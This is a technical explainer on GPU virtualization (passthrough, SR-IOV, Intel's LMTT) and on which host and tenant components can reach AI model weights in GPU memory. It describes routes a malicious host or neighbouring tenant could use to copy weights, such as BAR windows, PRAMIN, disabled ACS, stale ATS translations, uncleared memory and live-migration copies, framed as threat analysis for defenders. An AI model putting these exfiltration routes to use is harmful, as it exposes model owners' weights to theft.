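# GPU virtualization choices and what each requires the host to be trusted for

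## Where do served weights sit, and which parts of the host can reach them?

GPU virtualization lets virtual machines use a physical server's graphics processors (GPUs). A virtual machine (VM) is a software-based computer with its own operating system and a share of the server's memory, and a cloud provider usually runs several on each server. The provider can give a VM an entire GPU, which is called PCIe passthrough after PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-in devices. The provider can also divide a GPU among VMs. SR-IOV, a PCIe standard, lets one device present several limited interfaces, each of which can go to a different VM. Nvidia's licensed vGPU software does a similar job, and Nvidia's data-center chips also offer Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits one GPU into hardware partitions.

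These choices put different pieces of the provider's software between a customer and the GPU's memory. That matters most when the memory holds the weights of an AI model, the billions of numbers that training produced and the model needs to run. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on hiding weights from thieves, points out that anyone who copies the weights can run, adapt or resell the model at almost no further cost.

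The *host* is the physical server together with the software its operator runs beneath the VMs. The *hypervisor* is the host software that creates VMs and controls their memory and devices. A *guest* is a VM and its contents, and a *tenant* is a customer or team that shares a server or GPU with others it does not trust. The *trusted computing base* is all the components that could expose the weights if they were malicious or broken, so a model's owner wants it to be small.

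### The path of a weight file

A careful owner encrypts the weights on disk. The provider's storage system, its network and the hypervisor's disk code all handle the encrypted file, but none of them can read the weights without the key.

The encryption stops protecting the weights once the serving program obtains the key, often from a separate key server, and decrypts the file into the guest's RAM. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about AMD's technology for protecting VMs, explains that disk encryption covers data at rest and network encryption covers data in transit, but neither covers data that a processor is working on. Guest RAM now holds both the weights and the key. The key is easier to steal because a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, and a thief who has it can decrypt a copy of the disk file later. If the guest uses an encrypted disk, decrypted weights may also remain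 in spare memory, where Linux keeps recently read files until something else needs the space.

Next the weights cross to the GPU. Usually, the guest's GPU driver gives the GPU a list of addresses, and the GPU's copy engines fetch the data from the server's memory by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without the CPU copying the data. The data normally travels unencrypted. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that an untrusted hypervisor can leak these transfers, and hardware on the link to the GPU can also record them. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network without loss from PCIe traffic alone.

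The weights end up in GPU memory, the fast memory mounted beside the GPU chip, which Nvidia's documents often call the framebuffer. A serving program loads them once at startup, and they stay there unchanged while the GPU reads them for every piece of text it generates. Jain and colleagues report that PyTorch and vLLM, two common software packages for running models, place weights in large contiguous blocks in a predictable order. A thief with a raw dump of the memory can therefore work out where one layer ends and the next begins without any record of the layout. Programs running on the GPU can read this memory, as can whatever software controls the GPU's address translation. The CPU can also read it, by a route explained below.

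Nvidia's GPUDirect Storage moves data between storage and GPU memory without going through the processor or guest RAM. An encrypted file is still encrypted when it reaches GPU memory, so something holding the key has to decrypt it there.

### Why the hypervisor can read guest RAM

Processors have traditionally arranged software in rings of privilege, where a more privileged ring could reach everything belonging to the less privileged ones. The hypervisor sits beneath the guest's operating system and is more privileged than any part of it.

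Address translation limits which memory a guest can reach. Programs in the guest use virtual addresses. The guest's operating system keeps page tables, lookup tables that convert those into addresses the guest treats as physical. The hypervisor keeps a second set, the nested page tables, which convert these addresses into real locations in the server's memory chips. The guest can reach only the locations that the second set maps. The scheme does not limit the hypervisor, which chooses those locations.

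In KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, a guest's RAM is memory that a program on the host supplies from its own address space. According to the interface documentation that Avi Kivity committed to the kernel, any object can back this memory, including an ordinary file. The host program is usually QEMU, which also emulates the rest of the VM's hardware. QEMU has a built-in command that writes a guest's memory to a file, with an optional start address and length, and administrators use it to debug crashed guests. Live migration, in which a provider moves a running VM to another server, depends on the same access because the host has to copy every page.

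An attacker who controls the host can access guest RAM, including any weights staged there, without an exploit. This is true under passthrough, SR-IOV, vGPU and MIG, because these options determine how guests use the GPU and don't change how guest RAM is protected. The exception is a *confidential VM*, whose memory the CPU encrypts and shields from the hypervisor. Nvidia's own protection for GPU memory requires a CPU that supports confidential VMs, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

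### What the IOMMU protects

A device that can perform DMA is dangerous to its server. A tenant who controls a GPU directly can make it read any memory address, including one that belongs to another tenant or to the hypervisor. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, which describes Linux's framework for giving VMs access to devices, calls DMA by far the most critical aspect of keeping such a system secure.

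The defence is the IOMMU, a hardware unit between the devices and the server's memory. It checks each DMA request against its own page tables, which host software fills in. VFIO's example program maps one megabyte of memory at device address zero with read and write permission, so the device can reach only that megabyte. For a VM, the hypervisor maps the guest's RAM in the same way. According to Red Hat, which makes virtualization software, a passed-through GPU can then reach the memory of its own VM but not that of other VMs or the host.

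The IOMMU protects the server's memory from the GPU but does not protect the GPU's memory from the host. It checks requests that devices make for server memory. When the CPU reads from the GPU, the CPU's own page tables govern the request, and the hypervisor controls those tables.

The IOMMU's protection of server memory has gaps that depend on how the devices are connected. Some PCIe bridges let two devices behind them exchange data without going through the IOMMU. Linux therefore sorts devices into IOMMU groups, each the smallest set that the hardware can isolate from everything else, and assigns ownership by group. VFIO also has a mode that works without an IOMMU, which an administrator has to enable through a setting with "unsafe" in its name.

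### The windows into GPU memory

The CPU accesses a PCIe device by reading and writing addresses that lead to the device instead of to RAM, a technique called memory-mapped I/O (MMIO). The device declares each range of addresses through a *base address register* (BAR), and engineers also call the range itself a BAR. On Nvidia GPUs, BAR0 leads to the control registers. According to Nvidia's manual for its management tool, BAR1 maps GPU memory so that the CPU or another device on the PCIe bus can access it directly.

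These windows can be very large. Nvidia's vGPU documentation lists the MMIO space that a large VM on VMware's hypervisor must set aside for each type of GPU: 64 GB for an L4, 256 GB for an H100, 512 GB for an H200 and 768 GB for a B200. The H100 figure is larger than the memory the CPU can see, since the common version of the card has only 80 GB. *"Failed to Power On" Virtual Machines with PCI Passthrough*, a support article from VMware's owner, Broadcom, gives the calculation, which rounds 80 GB up to the next power of two, 128, and then doubles it to 256. The rounding fits the PCI rule that a BAR's size must be a power of two, and the doubling presumably leaves room for the card's other BARs. The same calculation gives Nvidia's figures for the 40 GB A100 (128 GB) and the 141 GB H20 (512 GB), but not for the B200, whose figure is not a power of two.

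A 128 GB BAR1 window is large enough to expose all 80 GB of an H100's memory at once. Microsoft's *Resizable BAR support* describes the same outcome on Windows, where the BAR covers the GPU's entire memory once the system has resized it to its maximum.

Some systems use a much smaller window. The kernel patch *gpu: nova-core: Add BAR1 aperture type and size constant* (Fernandes, 2026) sets it at 256 MB for Nova, a new Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs. A small window makes access less convenient, but it can reach more memory by moving. The kernel's page on the *PRAMIN aperture mechanism* describes a 1 MiB window inside BAR0 that works this way, with a register that sets which part of GPU memory appears in it. The register holds 24 bits and counts in steps of 64 KiB, so it can address 1 TiB. Software that can write to this register could read all of an 80 GB A100's memory by moving the window through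 about 80,000 positions. The page covers GPUs up to the A100's generation, Ampere, and warns that later ones may differ.

PRAMIN also bypasses the GPU's own page tables. Like a CPU, a GPU translates the addresses its programs use, and the tables determine which parts of GPU memory and the server's memory each program can reach. This keeps two programs on one GPU apart. But a driver has to write the tables before they can work, and PRAMIN exists so that the CPU can reach GPU memory before then, without translation. BAR1 can work with or without translation; envytools' *PCI BARs and other means of accessing the GPU*, a community reference on Nvidia hardware, describes a mode in which BAR1 addresses correspond directly to GPU memory addresses.

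That makes four sets of tables between a program and the weights, with different owners.

| Tables | Accesses they govern | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Guest page tables | Programs in the guest reaching what the guest sees as memory | The guest's operating system |
| Nested page tables | The guest's CPU reaching real RAM and device BARs | The hypervisor |
| IOMMU page tables | Devices reaching the server's memory by DMA | The hypervisor |
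| GPU page tables | GPU programs reaching GPU memory or server memory | The GPU driver, in the guest or on the host, sometimes with GPU firmware |

None of the four prevents the hypervisor from accessing a BAR with its own CPU instructions. When a hypervisor maps a BAR into a guest, it can still create another mapping for itself. Researchers had to add a mechanism to block this access. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes one such design, HIX, which sets up a protected hardware path so that the operating system can neither change the address mapping of the GPU's MMIO region nor infer the commands and data that pass through it.

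Nvidia's newer combined systems, the GH200, GB200 and GB300, connect an Nvidia CPU to the GPU by a direct chip-to-chip link. Either processor can address the other's memory, so the CPU hardly needs a window to reach GPU memory. Nvidia's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)* explains that by default these systems present GPU memory to the operating system as another bank of system memory for it to manage.

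### How large the weights are, and how fast they move

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 8 bits, a common precision for serving, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 GB, one with 70 billion about 70 GB, and one with a trillion about 1 TB. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. The trillion-parameter model leaves about 128 GB of that, or 16 GB per GPU, for the working state of every conversation in progress.

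Whether a model shares its GPU depends on how much of the memory it fills. The 7 GB model alone would waste most of an 80 GB H100, so the owner has good reason to share the card. The 70 GB model leaves only 10 GB free, too little to be worth offering to anyone else. Larger models are spread over several GPUs and take all of each. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of a 229-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on four and on eight Nvidia B200s. Its weights, roughly 115 GB, would have fitted in the 183 GB of usable memory on one B200, but operators use extra GPUs for speed as well as memory.

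Large models seldom share a GPU, but this becomes less true as GPU memory grows and weights are stored at lower precision. Two 70 GB models would fit on one B200 with 43 GB to spare, and at 4 bits each would shrink to 35 GB.

A PCIe 5.0 link carries 32 billion bits per second on each lane in each direction, so sixteen lanes carry 64 GB/s each way, or about 63 after encoding overhead. The often-quoted figure of 128 GB/s adds the two directions together. At 63 GB/s, 70 GB of weights takes 1.1 seconds to transfer, and perhaps 1.4 at a more realistic 50 GB/s. Loading from disk normally takes much longer, so the link is rarely the bottleneck in a restart. With encryption, Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for copies between a confidential VM and a GPU, a rate at which the same transfer takes seven seconds. A terabyte of weights split evenly over eight GPUs puts 125 GB on each link, which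 takes two seconds at full speed and about 12.5 with encryption.

The weights spend seconds crossing the link to the GPU and then weeks or months in GPU memory. An attacker who can only watch the link has to be watching during a load, whereas one who can read GPU memory can choose when to copy the weights and has plenty of idle time on the link to send them out. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called TunnelS, in which a host with modified drivers copied GPU memory out during such idle periods without interrupting the model's work.

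### Two adversaries and three tests

The first adversary is a malicious or compromised host, which could mean a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. Accidents can have the same effect. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* mentions a crash dump that happens to contain a customer's data, and notes that the customer often has no way to detect such an exposure. This adversary starts with access to the guest RAM, nested page tables, IOMMU tables and BARs described above.

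The second adversary is another tenant, which can run any program in its own VM and perhaps on a share of the same GPU. It cannot edit the hypervisor's tables, so to reach the weights it has to find an isolation boundary that leaks or shared software that mishandles its requests.

A claim that an arrangement is "isolated" means little unless it names the adversary, because a measure that works against one adversary may do nothing against another. CloakLM scatters a model's weights across GPU memory so that a raw dump no longer shows recognisable layers. This is meant to hinder outsiders such as other tenants, neighbouring GPUs and people with probes on the bus. CloakLM states that it does not defend against a compromised hypervisor or host operating system, which could read the map of where the weights are stored. The benchmark by Asad and Grunseid instead treats the machine's operator as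 the adversary.

Three tests make the comparison concrete for any way of attaching a GPU:

1. Which components can read the GPU memory that holds the weights?
2. Which components set its boundaries, by writing page tables, creating partitions or assigning devices?
3. Which of those components accept input from tenants?

The second test matters because a component that can't read the weights directly may still be able to change a boundary so that something else can. The third test identifies where the second adversary can become the first. If a component that can read everyone's memory also interprets commands from tenants, one bug in handling those commands could give a tenant the powers of the host.

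The same hypervisor that can read ordinary guest RAM also writes the tables that divide it among guests. Together with helpers such as QEMU, it also handles the requests made whenever any guest on the server uses an emulated disk or network card.

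## What must the host be trusted for when a VM gets a whole GPU?

With PCIe passthrough on Linux, the host assigns a whole GPU to one VM through VFIO. The Linux kernel documentation describes a VM in this arrangement as a userspace driver, meaning that to the host, the guest is an ordinary program that operates a PCIe device. The host needs very little GPU software, but it still controls the nested page tables, the IOMMU tables and the BARs.

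### How the GPU changes hands

A host that has been using the GPU must release it before a VM can use it. In Nvidia's *Using GPU Pass-Through*, the administrator checks that no process is using the GPU, takes a lock that confirms this, unbinds the GPU from the Nvidia driver and binds it to vfio-pci, a small driver that only passes the device on. Trifonov and Strumecki (2026), in *GPU Virtualization with VFIO, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, and AMD SR-IOV*, describe doing this at CloudRift, a company that rents out GPUs. They stop the monitoring software, turn off persistence mode (a setting that keeps the driver loaded when nothing is using the GPU) and unload four Nvidia kernel modules before unbinding the GPU, and a single process left running can block the whole sequence.

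Cluster management software can automate part of the switch. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* covers a driver that turns persistence mode off before it rebinds the GPU and restores the setting afterwards. Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* advises operators not to install the GPU driver on the host, which avoids the problem. A stub driver holds the GPU until a VM needs it.

QEMU then opens the device through VFIO and has the guest's RAM mapped in the IOMMU's page tables at the addresses the guest uses. In an example from the talk *VFIO* (Williamson, 2011), a page has the guest address 0x1000 but is actually at 0x12345000. When the device writes to 0x1000, the IOMMU sends the write to 0x12345000. The guest's driver has only guest addresses to give the GPU, and this translation ensures that transfers still reach the right place.

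QEMU also maps the GPU's BARs into the guest, so the guest's reads and writes go straight to the device without host software handling each one. But QEMU emulates the registers that set each BAR's address. Maurice, Neumann and colleagues explain in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment* (2014) that a guest that could change the real registers might point a BAR at a device belonging to another VM or to the hypervisor.

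CloudRift also hides the GPU's ROM from the guest. Otherwise the guest's firmware would try to run start-up code stored on the card, which can hang the boot. Hiding the ROM also improves security, since an earlier tenant may have had access to the card.

Finally the guest boots and loads the full Nvidia driver, which writes the GPU's page tables and allocates memory for the weights. The guest also supplies some of the GPU's internal software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces this on an H100. The driver sends firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which handles the GPU's initialization and resource management. A separate security processor on the GPU checks Nvidia's signatures before the firmware runs.

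### What passthrough removes from the host

While the VM runs, only the guest's driver operates the GPU. If every GPU in the server goes to a VM this way, the host does not need Nvidia's vGPU Manager, and host tools such as nvidia-smi cannot detect the GPUs. This removes a lot of code from the trusted computing base. Maurice and colleagues point out that GPU drivers are complex and that outsiders could not inspect Nvidia's. When one host driver serves several guests, an attacker who compromises it can break the isolation between all of them.

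Passthrough also removes a routine reason for the host to copy GPU memory. Trifonov and Strumecki note that a passed-through GPU cannot take part in live migration, so their setup needs no host component to save and restore that memory.

Passthrough also prevents other tenants from using the GPU at the same time. Maurice and colleagues distinguish a *parallel adversary*, who shares the GPU with the victim while both are running, from a *serial adversary*, who gets it before or after the victim. Passthrough rules out the parallel adversary. Red Hat ranks it as the strongest form of isolation for this reason, but warns that it does not by itself isolate high-speed links between GPUs.

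One common, convenient setup loses part of this gain by keeping the Nvidia driver in the host's kernel. Trifonov and Strumecki describe servers where the host runs jobs on some GPUs using Nvidia's open-source driver, while VMs use the rest. A flaw in that driver could let an attacker take control of the host, and with it every GPU that the host has passed to a VM.

A tenant can still send input to a few host components: QEMU's emulated registers, the VFIO code behind them and the IOMMU. Maurice and colleagues name QEMU and the IOMMU as the two attack targets under passthrough. These components give a tenant far less to attack than a complete GPU driver would.

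### Neighbours behind the same switch

GPU servers often connect several devices through PCIe switches, which may forward a request from one device directly to another. Suppose Alice and Bob rent GPUs behind the same switch, and Alice programs her GPU to read an address inside the BAR1 window of Bob's GPU. If the switch forwards the request directly, it bypasses the IOMMU, and the read returns whatever part of Bob's GPU memory the window exposes at that moment, possibly including weights.

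*Access Control Services* (ACS) is the PCIe feature that prevents this. Linux requires four ACS functions before it treats a device as isolated. According to a comment in kernel code that Gunthorpe, an Nvidia engineer, proposed to reuse, these functions together stop a device from forging the ID that marks its requests, which the IOMMU uses to choose the page tables. They also make the switch send all requests and replies up towards the IOMMU, even when the destination is another device below the same switch.

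Linux puts devices that it can't isolate from each other in the same IOMMU group. According to Williamson's *iommu groups inside and out* (2014), if any component between a device and the IOMMU lacks ACS, Linux must assume that traffic can turn around at the highest such component, so that nothing below it is isolated. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* adds that ACS is often missing from switches and from cards that contain several devices. VFIO does not let a VM use a group while a host driver is still bound to any device in it.

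This protects tenants only if Linux works out the groups correctly, and for years it got one case wrong. *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS* (Gunthorpe, 2025) describes two devices below a switch whose downstream ports have ACS turned off. Linux put the devices in separate groups even though each could reach the other's BARs, so an administrator could have assigned them to different tenants without being warned. Gunthorpe called this "a serious failure for the VFIO security model" and guessed that it had gone unnoticed because people rarely use the kernel options that turn ACS off.

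Operators of AI servers have a motive to turn ACS off. Without it, GPUs and network cards behind the same switch can exchange data directly, which is usually faster than sending it through the processor. A server set up that way for one company's training run, and later rented out one GPU at a time, would have this problem.

ACS on a port restricts where the devices behind it can send traffic, but not which devices can send traffic to them. If Alice's port has ACS off, her GPU can reach Bob's even if his port has ACS on. Gunthorpe's patches would therefore put every device below the switch in one group if any port is permissive. On an Nvidia Grace system with five switches from two vendors, the patches widened the groups as intended.

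IOMMU groups can also come out too large, which the operator discovers at once. Kohler (2026), reporting on the patch *Enable ACS only after configuring IOMMU for OF platforms*, described servers where the number of groups fell from about 90 to about 60 after a kernel update changed when Linux turns ACS on. One of the new groups contained both a storage controller meant for a VM and the server's boot disk, so the VM would not start. When groups are too small, the VMs run normally and no error appears.

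### Translations that the GPU remembers

*Address Translation Services* (ATS) let a device request a translation from the IOMMU once, cache it and mark later requests as already translated. This saves time, but the IOMMU no longer looks up each request, so when the host takes back a page of memory, it has to rely on the device to delete the cached translation.

*Quarantine device upon ATC invalidation timeout* (Chen, 2026) describes a possible failure with Arm's IOMMU design, which Nvidia's Grace processors use. The host tells the device to delete a cached address translation, the device does not respond in time, and the Linux driver ignores the error and continues. The host may then give the page to someone else while the device can still write to it. Chen was worried about silent data corruption, but an outdated translation could also allow reads. If the page's new owner is another tenant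 loading a model, those reads could return decrypted weights. Chen's patches would stop a device that fails this way from using ATS until a reset restores it.

ACS mistakes can expose GPU memory directly through a neighbour's BAR. ATS failures expose the server's RAM instead, where weights stay only briefly unless the guest keeps a copy.

### What the host can still do

ACS and the IOMMU restrain devices and the tenants who program them. They do not restrain the host, which configures both.

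The host's most direct route to the weights is through the BARs. Linux presents each PCIe device as a directory of files, and the listing in Williamson's talk includes separate files for the device's BARs. An administrator can map a BAR's file into a program and read the device through it. Some kernel settings block this while a driver holds the device, but an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore them. QEMU doesn't need these files because it already maps the BARs into its own address space to pass them to the guest.

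On a machine without virtualization, Maurice and colleagues used administrator rights to copy all of the GPU's memory through one of these windows, PRAMIN, which they moved a megabyte at a time. The same method returned only meaningless values inside VMs on their own Xen server and on Amazon's cloud, because QEMU emulates the registers involved. That emulation restricts the guest, but the host works with the real device, much as the researchers did on the machine without virtualization.

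Their cards date from 2014 or earlier, but the host also has full access to an H100's memory unless the GPU is running in confidential mode.

A guest would notice the host using some of its powers more than others. The last column below is based on how the mechanisms work, and nobody appears to have systematically tested what a guest can detect.

| Host action | What the host gains | What the guest would notice |
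|---|---|---|
| Reading guest RAM | Staged weights, decryption keys and the driver's own records | Nothing |
| Reading BAR1 as the guest's driver has set it up | Whatever GPU memory the window currently exposes | Nothing, or a slightly busier link |
| Moving a window such as PRAMIN | Any part of GPU memory, on GPUs with such a window | Possible errors if the guest's driver uses the window at the same moment |
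| Adding an IOMMU entry | A GPU that can reach more of the server's memory | Nothing |
| Removing or redirecting an IOMMU entry | Control over what the GPU reads, or where its output goes | Failed transfers or corrupted data, unless the host forwards the data faithfully |
| Turning off ACS on a switch | A path from a neighbouring device to the GPU's BARs | Nothing |
| Resetting or detaching the GPU | The GPU itself, perhaps with its memory intact | The GPU disappears and the model stops |

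A host can read the weights from guest RAM or a BAR, so it doesn't need the disruptive methods to get them. It can also modify the guest's software in RAM so that the guest's own driver copies the weights out of the GPU. This is harder to do without causing a crash, but it doesn't depend on the layout of the BARs.

A customer whose GPU disappears may not be able to tell whether the host removed it, because GPUs also fail for innocent reasons. In their threat model for the H100, Gu and colleagues assume that the host can detach GPUs, move them between VMs, replace their firmware and watch the traffic on the link. They also include the baseboard management controller, a separate computer that lets operators manage a server remotely, even when the main operating system is not running. An operator therefore has to secure this controller as well as the hypervisor.

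The host software may also change during a rental. Matlack's 2026 kernel patch *PCI: liveupdate* is part of a proposal to keep passed-through devices working while the host replaces its kernel. The patch limits this to devices that are alone in their IOMMU group, with ACS on in every bridge above them. With such a feature, a provider's assurance about the kernel running when a VM starts would not cover a kernel that replaces it later.

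### Clearing the memory for the next tenant

When a VM shuts down, the host resets the GPU, usually with a *function-level reset*, which restarts one PCIe function without restarting the rest of the server. The reset can fail. CloudRift published logs in which the kernel waited more than 65 seconds for a GPU to come back and then timed out, and one of the server's processor cores locked up for 26 seconds. The GPU still appeared in the device list with its driver attached, so a scheduler that checked only those two things might have offered it to another customer.

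A successful reset does not necessarily clear the GPU's memory, which a serial adversary could exploit. Maurice and colleagues tested for this on two hypervisors, Xen and KVM, both with the IOMMU active. One program wrote recognisable strings into GPU memory. The researchers then interrupted the GPU's use in some way and ran a second program that searched for the strings.

With error correction (ECC) turned off, the strings survived a restart of the VM, a reset of the GPU, and the destruction of the VM, after which a newly created VM could read them. Only a hard reboot of the physical machine removed them. With ECC on, a new VM found nothing, because the Nvidia driver cleared the memory when it loaded. Since the driver didn't clear the memory when ECC was off, the researchers concluded that the clearing was for error correction, not security.

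Tenants controlled the ECC setting, and they had a reason to disable it because ECC took up 12.5% of the card's memory. Maurice and colleagues imagined an attacker who distributes a VM image with ECC turned off, waits for victims to use it and then tries to rent the same GPUs after them. They did not attempt this because it would have meant renting many machines with no guarantee of getting a victim's GPU. Amazon's GPU instances had ECC on by default, and its security team told the researchers that it already dealt with such concerns before handing over each machine.

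The cards in these experiments are long obsolete, and their behaviour is not evidence that an H100 leaks. But a customer still has to ask who clears the memory and when. On an H100 in confidential mode, the function-level reset scrubs the memory and registers before the next tenant gets the GPU.

With ordinary passthrough, whether GPU memory is cleared between VMs depends on the provider. Nvidia's steps for moving a GPU from its driver to vfio-pci on a KVM host don't include a separate step for clearing memory, and neither does the sequence that Trifonov and Strumecki use when a VM ends. Resetting the GPU or loading a driver may well clear the memory, but neither procedure includes a check that it did.

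CloudRift's sequence also gives the GPU back to the host's Nvidia driver and runs a short test program on it. Host software that had no part in running the VM can then reach anything the reset left in the GPU's memory. An operator can avoid this by keeping the GPU bound to vfio-pci or a stub driver between customers.

OpenStack is widely used software for running clouds. Its *Support for "one time use" devices*, written for the second release of 2025, treats leftover data as a current problem and gives a GPU with "sensitive residue in memory" as an example of a device that needs cleaning between tenants. Nova, the OpenStack component that manages VMs, does not do the cleaning, and by default it returns a device to the pool as soon as the customer deletes the VM. The new option marks the device as reserved when Nova assigns it, and no other customer can get the device until the operator's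 own procedure removes the mark.

This gives an operator a reliable place to put a cleaning step, but the operator still has to write that step and turn the option on. The first version covers whole devices but not the virtual functions of a divided device.

The GPU's driver could do the cleaning, but under passthrough the tenant controls the driver. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* describes a feature of AMD's driver that clears the GPU's registers and a small on-chip memory between jobs. The feature does not clear the main GPU memory, which holds the weights. A cleaning step in the guest also does not run if the VM crashes or the host kills it.

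A model's owner can still overwrite the weights before giving up the GPU, and should, because the owner is the one harmed if they leak. However, overwriting can miss some of the data. Maurice and colleagues wrote a program that allocated as much GPU memory as it could and overwrote it. When they then read the entire memory through PRAMIN, they found some of the old data in fragments that the allocator had not handed out. No data survived a hard reboot, which cuts the power, in any of their tests, but a provider would have to restart a server whose other GPUs may be in use.

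### Firmware and settings that outlast a tenant

A hard reboot does not undo changes to the GPU's firmware, which is kept in permanent storage on the card. A serial adversary can therefore use the GPU first, alter its firmware, give it back and wait for the next customer to load a model. OpenStack's operator documentation recommends reinstalling known-good firmware between users "to avoid a hijack attack", although the advice is about devices in general.

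Bethwaite (2018), in *outstanding issues with GPU passthrough*, a message to other OpenStack operators, reported that an Nvidia employee strongly advised against reinstalling GPU firmware because a failed installation could ruin the card. Bethwaite also warned that QEMU and KVM did not block guests from problematic parts of the GPU's configuration space, so an operator could not rely on the hypervisor to prevent changes and could not easily reverse them.

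Signed firmware has since made the attack harder. On the H100, the security processor goes through its own secure boot and then rejects GSP firmware that lacks Nvidia's signature. The driver in each new guest also reloads the GSP's firmware, so a departing tenant's copy does not carry over. However, a signature proves only that Nvidia made the firmware. If a GPU accepts old versions, a tenant could install a genuine one with a known flaw. Preventing this requires a separate check of the version number.

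Settings can persist as well. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 can store its confidential-mode setting in a memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect at the next reset. The ECC setting that Maurice and colleagues studied also took effect only after a reboot or reset. A tenant who can change such a setting may therefore determine how the GPU starts for the next customer, unless the operator checks and restores the settings between tenants.

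## What does SR-IOV separate, and who divides the GPU's memory?

Passthrough gives a tenant all of the GPU's controls, so a tenant's changes to firmware and settings can affect the next tenant. With SR-IOV, the host keeps the full controls and gives each guest a smaller interface to the same GPU. Several guests can then share one GPU, but the host has to keep a GPU driver running to manage them.

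### One device that looks like several

The host keeps the *physical function* (PF), the interface with full control of the device. Guests get *virtual functions* (VFs), which have limited controls. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Express I/O Virtualization Howto* (2009), SR-IOV is off by default, and the PF controls how many VFs exist. Writing 4 to the file `sriov_numvfs` creates four new PCIe devices, which Linux treats as if they had just been plugged in. Linux lets a compatible host driver attach to each new VF unless the administrator turns that off first.

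Each VF has its own BARs, through which its driver reaches a set of registers. It also has its own *requester ID*, made up of a bus, device and function number. The GPU marks each DMA request with the ID of the VF that the request is for, and the IOMMU uses that ID to choose the page tables. If Alice's and Bob's VMs have VFs on the same GPU and both VFs read address 0x1000, the IOMMU looks up the address in each VM's own tables and sends Alice's request to her VM's RAM and Bob's to his.

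A VF looks much like a whole GPU to the hypervisor. Trifonov and Strumecki attach both to a VM in almost the same way, changing only the PCIe address.

The separation depends on the GPU marking each request with the correct ID. The ACS check in a switch catches a device that uses an ID from another part of the server, but it compares only bus numbers, so it would not detect a GPU that used the wrong ID for one of its own VFs on the same bus.

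### What the standard leaves out

The IOMMU checks only requests that leave the GPU. When a GPU program reads weights from GPU memory, the request goes from the chip to the memory beside it and never crosses the PCIe link. SR-IOV therefore separates the VFs' access to the server's memory, but it does not specify how the device should divide its own memory.

This matters more for GPUs than for network cards, which have used SR-IOV for years. A network card holds each packet briefly, while a GPU may hold a model's weights for months.

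Each vendor has to divide the memory with its own combination of hardware, firmware and PF driver. Intel's design is the easiest to examine because the source code of its driver, Xe, is part of Linux and shows which component does each job. However, AI companies serve far fewer models on Intel GPUs than on Nvidia's.

### How Intel divides the memory

Before a VF can work, Xe's PF driver has to give it some GPU memory, part of a global address space, ID numbers for submitting work, and limits on how long the VF may run (Wajdeczko, 2024, *drm/xe/pf*). The PF driver stops using those resources itself. It then sends the details to the GuC, a small processor on Intel GPUs whose firmware schedules the GPU's work. The GuC later passes most of those details to the guest's driver when that driver starts.

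By default, the PF driver gives each VF a fair share of the GPU's memory. The administrator can choose a different amount for each VF with vram_quota, a setting new in Linux kernel 7.0 and described in a kernel documentation entry dated February 2026. On GPUs that support it, the administrator can also change the quota while VFs are in use, although the firmware may refuse the change.

The hardware enforces these shares with the *Local Memory Translation Table* (LMTT), which does for GPU memory what nested page tables do for a guest's RAM. The guest's driver still writes page tables for its own GPU programs, but those tables map only to addresses that the guest treats as GPU memory. The LMTT translates those addresses into physical locations.

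Intel's *Multi-Level LMTT Structure* (2023) describes a top-level table with one entry for each VF. Each entry points to a second table that belongs to that VF alone. The second table points to a third, where an entry gives the location in the GPU's memory.

Suppose a GPU has 24 GB of memory. The host keeps the first 2 GB, gives the next 8 GB to Alice's VF, and gives the 8 GB after that to Bob's. Each guest sees 8 GB of memory starting at address zero. When Alice's program reads address 5 GB, the GPU uses the entry for her VF to reach the real location at 7 GB. The same address in Bob's program leads to 15 GB. Alice cannot reach Bob's weights by trying other addresses because no entry in her tables leads to his memory.

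The Linux kernel source file for the *Local Memory Translation Table* (LMTT, 2023) confirms that only the physical function (PF) driver manages these tables. The driver creates empty tables for each virtual function (VF), fills them in, and writes the top-level table's location to a GPU register, which it must rewrite after every hardware reset. If it cannot set up the LMTT, it should not enable any VFs.

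Some details of the code affect how far a tenant can rely on the boundary:

- The LMTT sits in GPU memory, along with the data it protects. A guest that could write to that area could give itself access to everything else, so the tables must never include an entry that leads to the tables themselves.
- The function that fills in the entries does not check whether another VF already uses the same memory. It relies on the rest of the driver to have allocated each piece only once.
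- When the driver removes a VF's tables, it tells the GPU to delete any cached translations. It then frees the tables without checking whether the deletion succeeded. As in the ATS failure that Chen described, the GPU might go on using an old translation, though the code alone does not show whether a tenant could cause this.

### What the PF driver can read

The LMTT limits the VFs but not the PF. The host keeps the PF's BARs, so it can still read GPU memory through them, as it can under passthrough. According to Wajdeczko, the PF can also reach a VF's registers by adding a fixed offset to their addresses.

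Intel has also written code that copies a guest's GPU memory to the host for live migration, which passthrough normally rules out. *vfio/xe* (Winiarski, 2025) adds live migration for Intel's VFs. The PF driver saves the VF's registers, firmware state, address mappings and memory, and VFIO passes the data to the host program moving the VM.

The driver finds the memory it allocated to the VF and has the GPU copy all of it into the server's RAM. It copies in pieces because GPU memory can be larger than the server's free RAM. Winiarski's patch for this step limits each piece to 512 MB, so a VF with 8 GB needs 16 pieces. The same code can copy data from RAM to the VF's memory, which would let a host replace the weights as well as steal them.

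A normal migration stops the VF during the copy because the hardware cannot track which parts of memory change in the meantime. An attacker stealing model weights would not need to stop it, because the weights don't change while the model is being served. If the attacker controlled the host's kernel, they could modify the driver to copy the memory while the model kept running.

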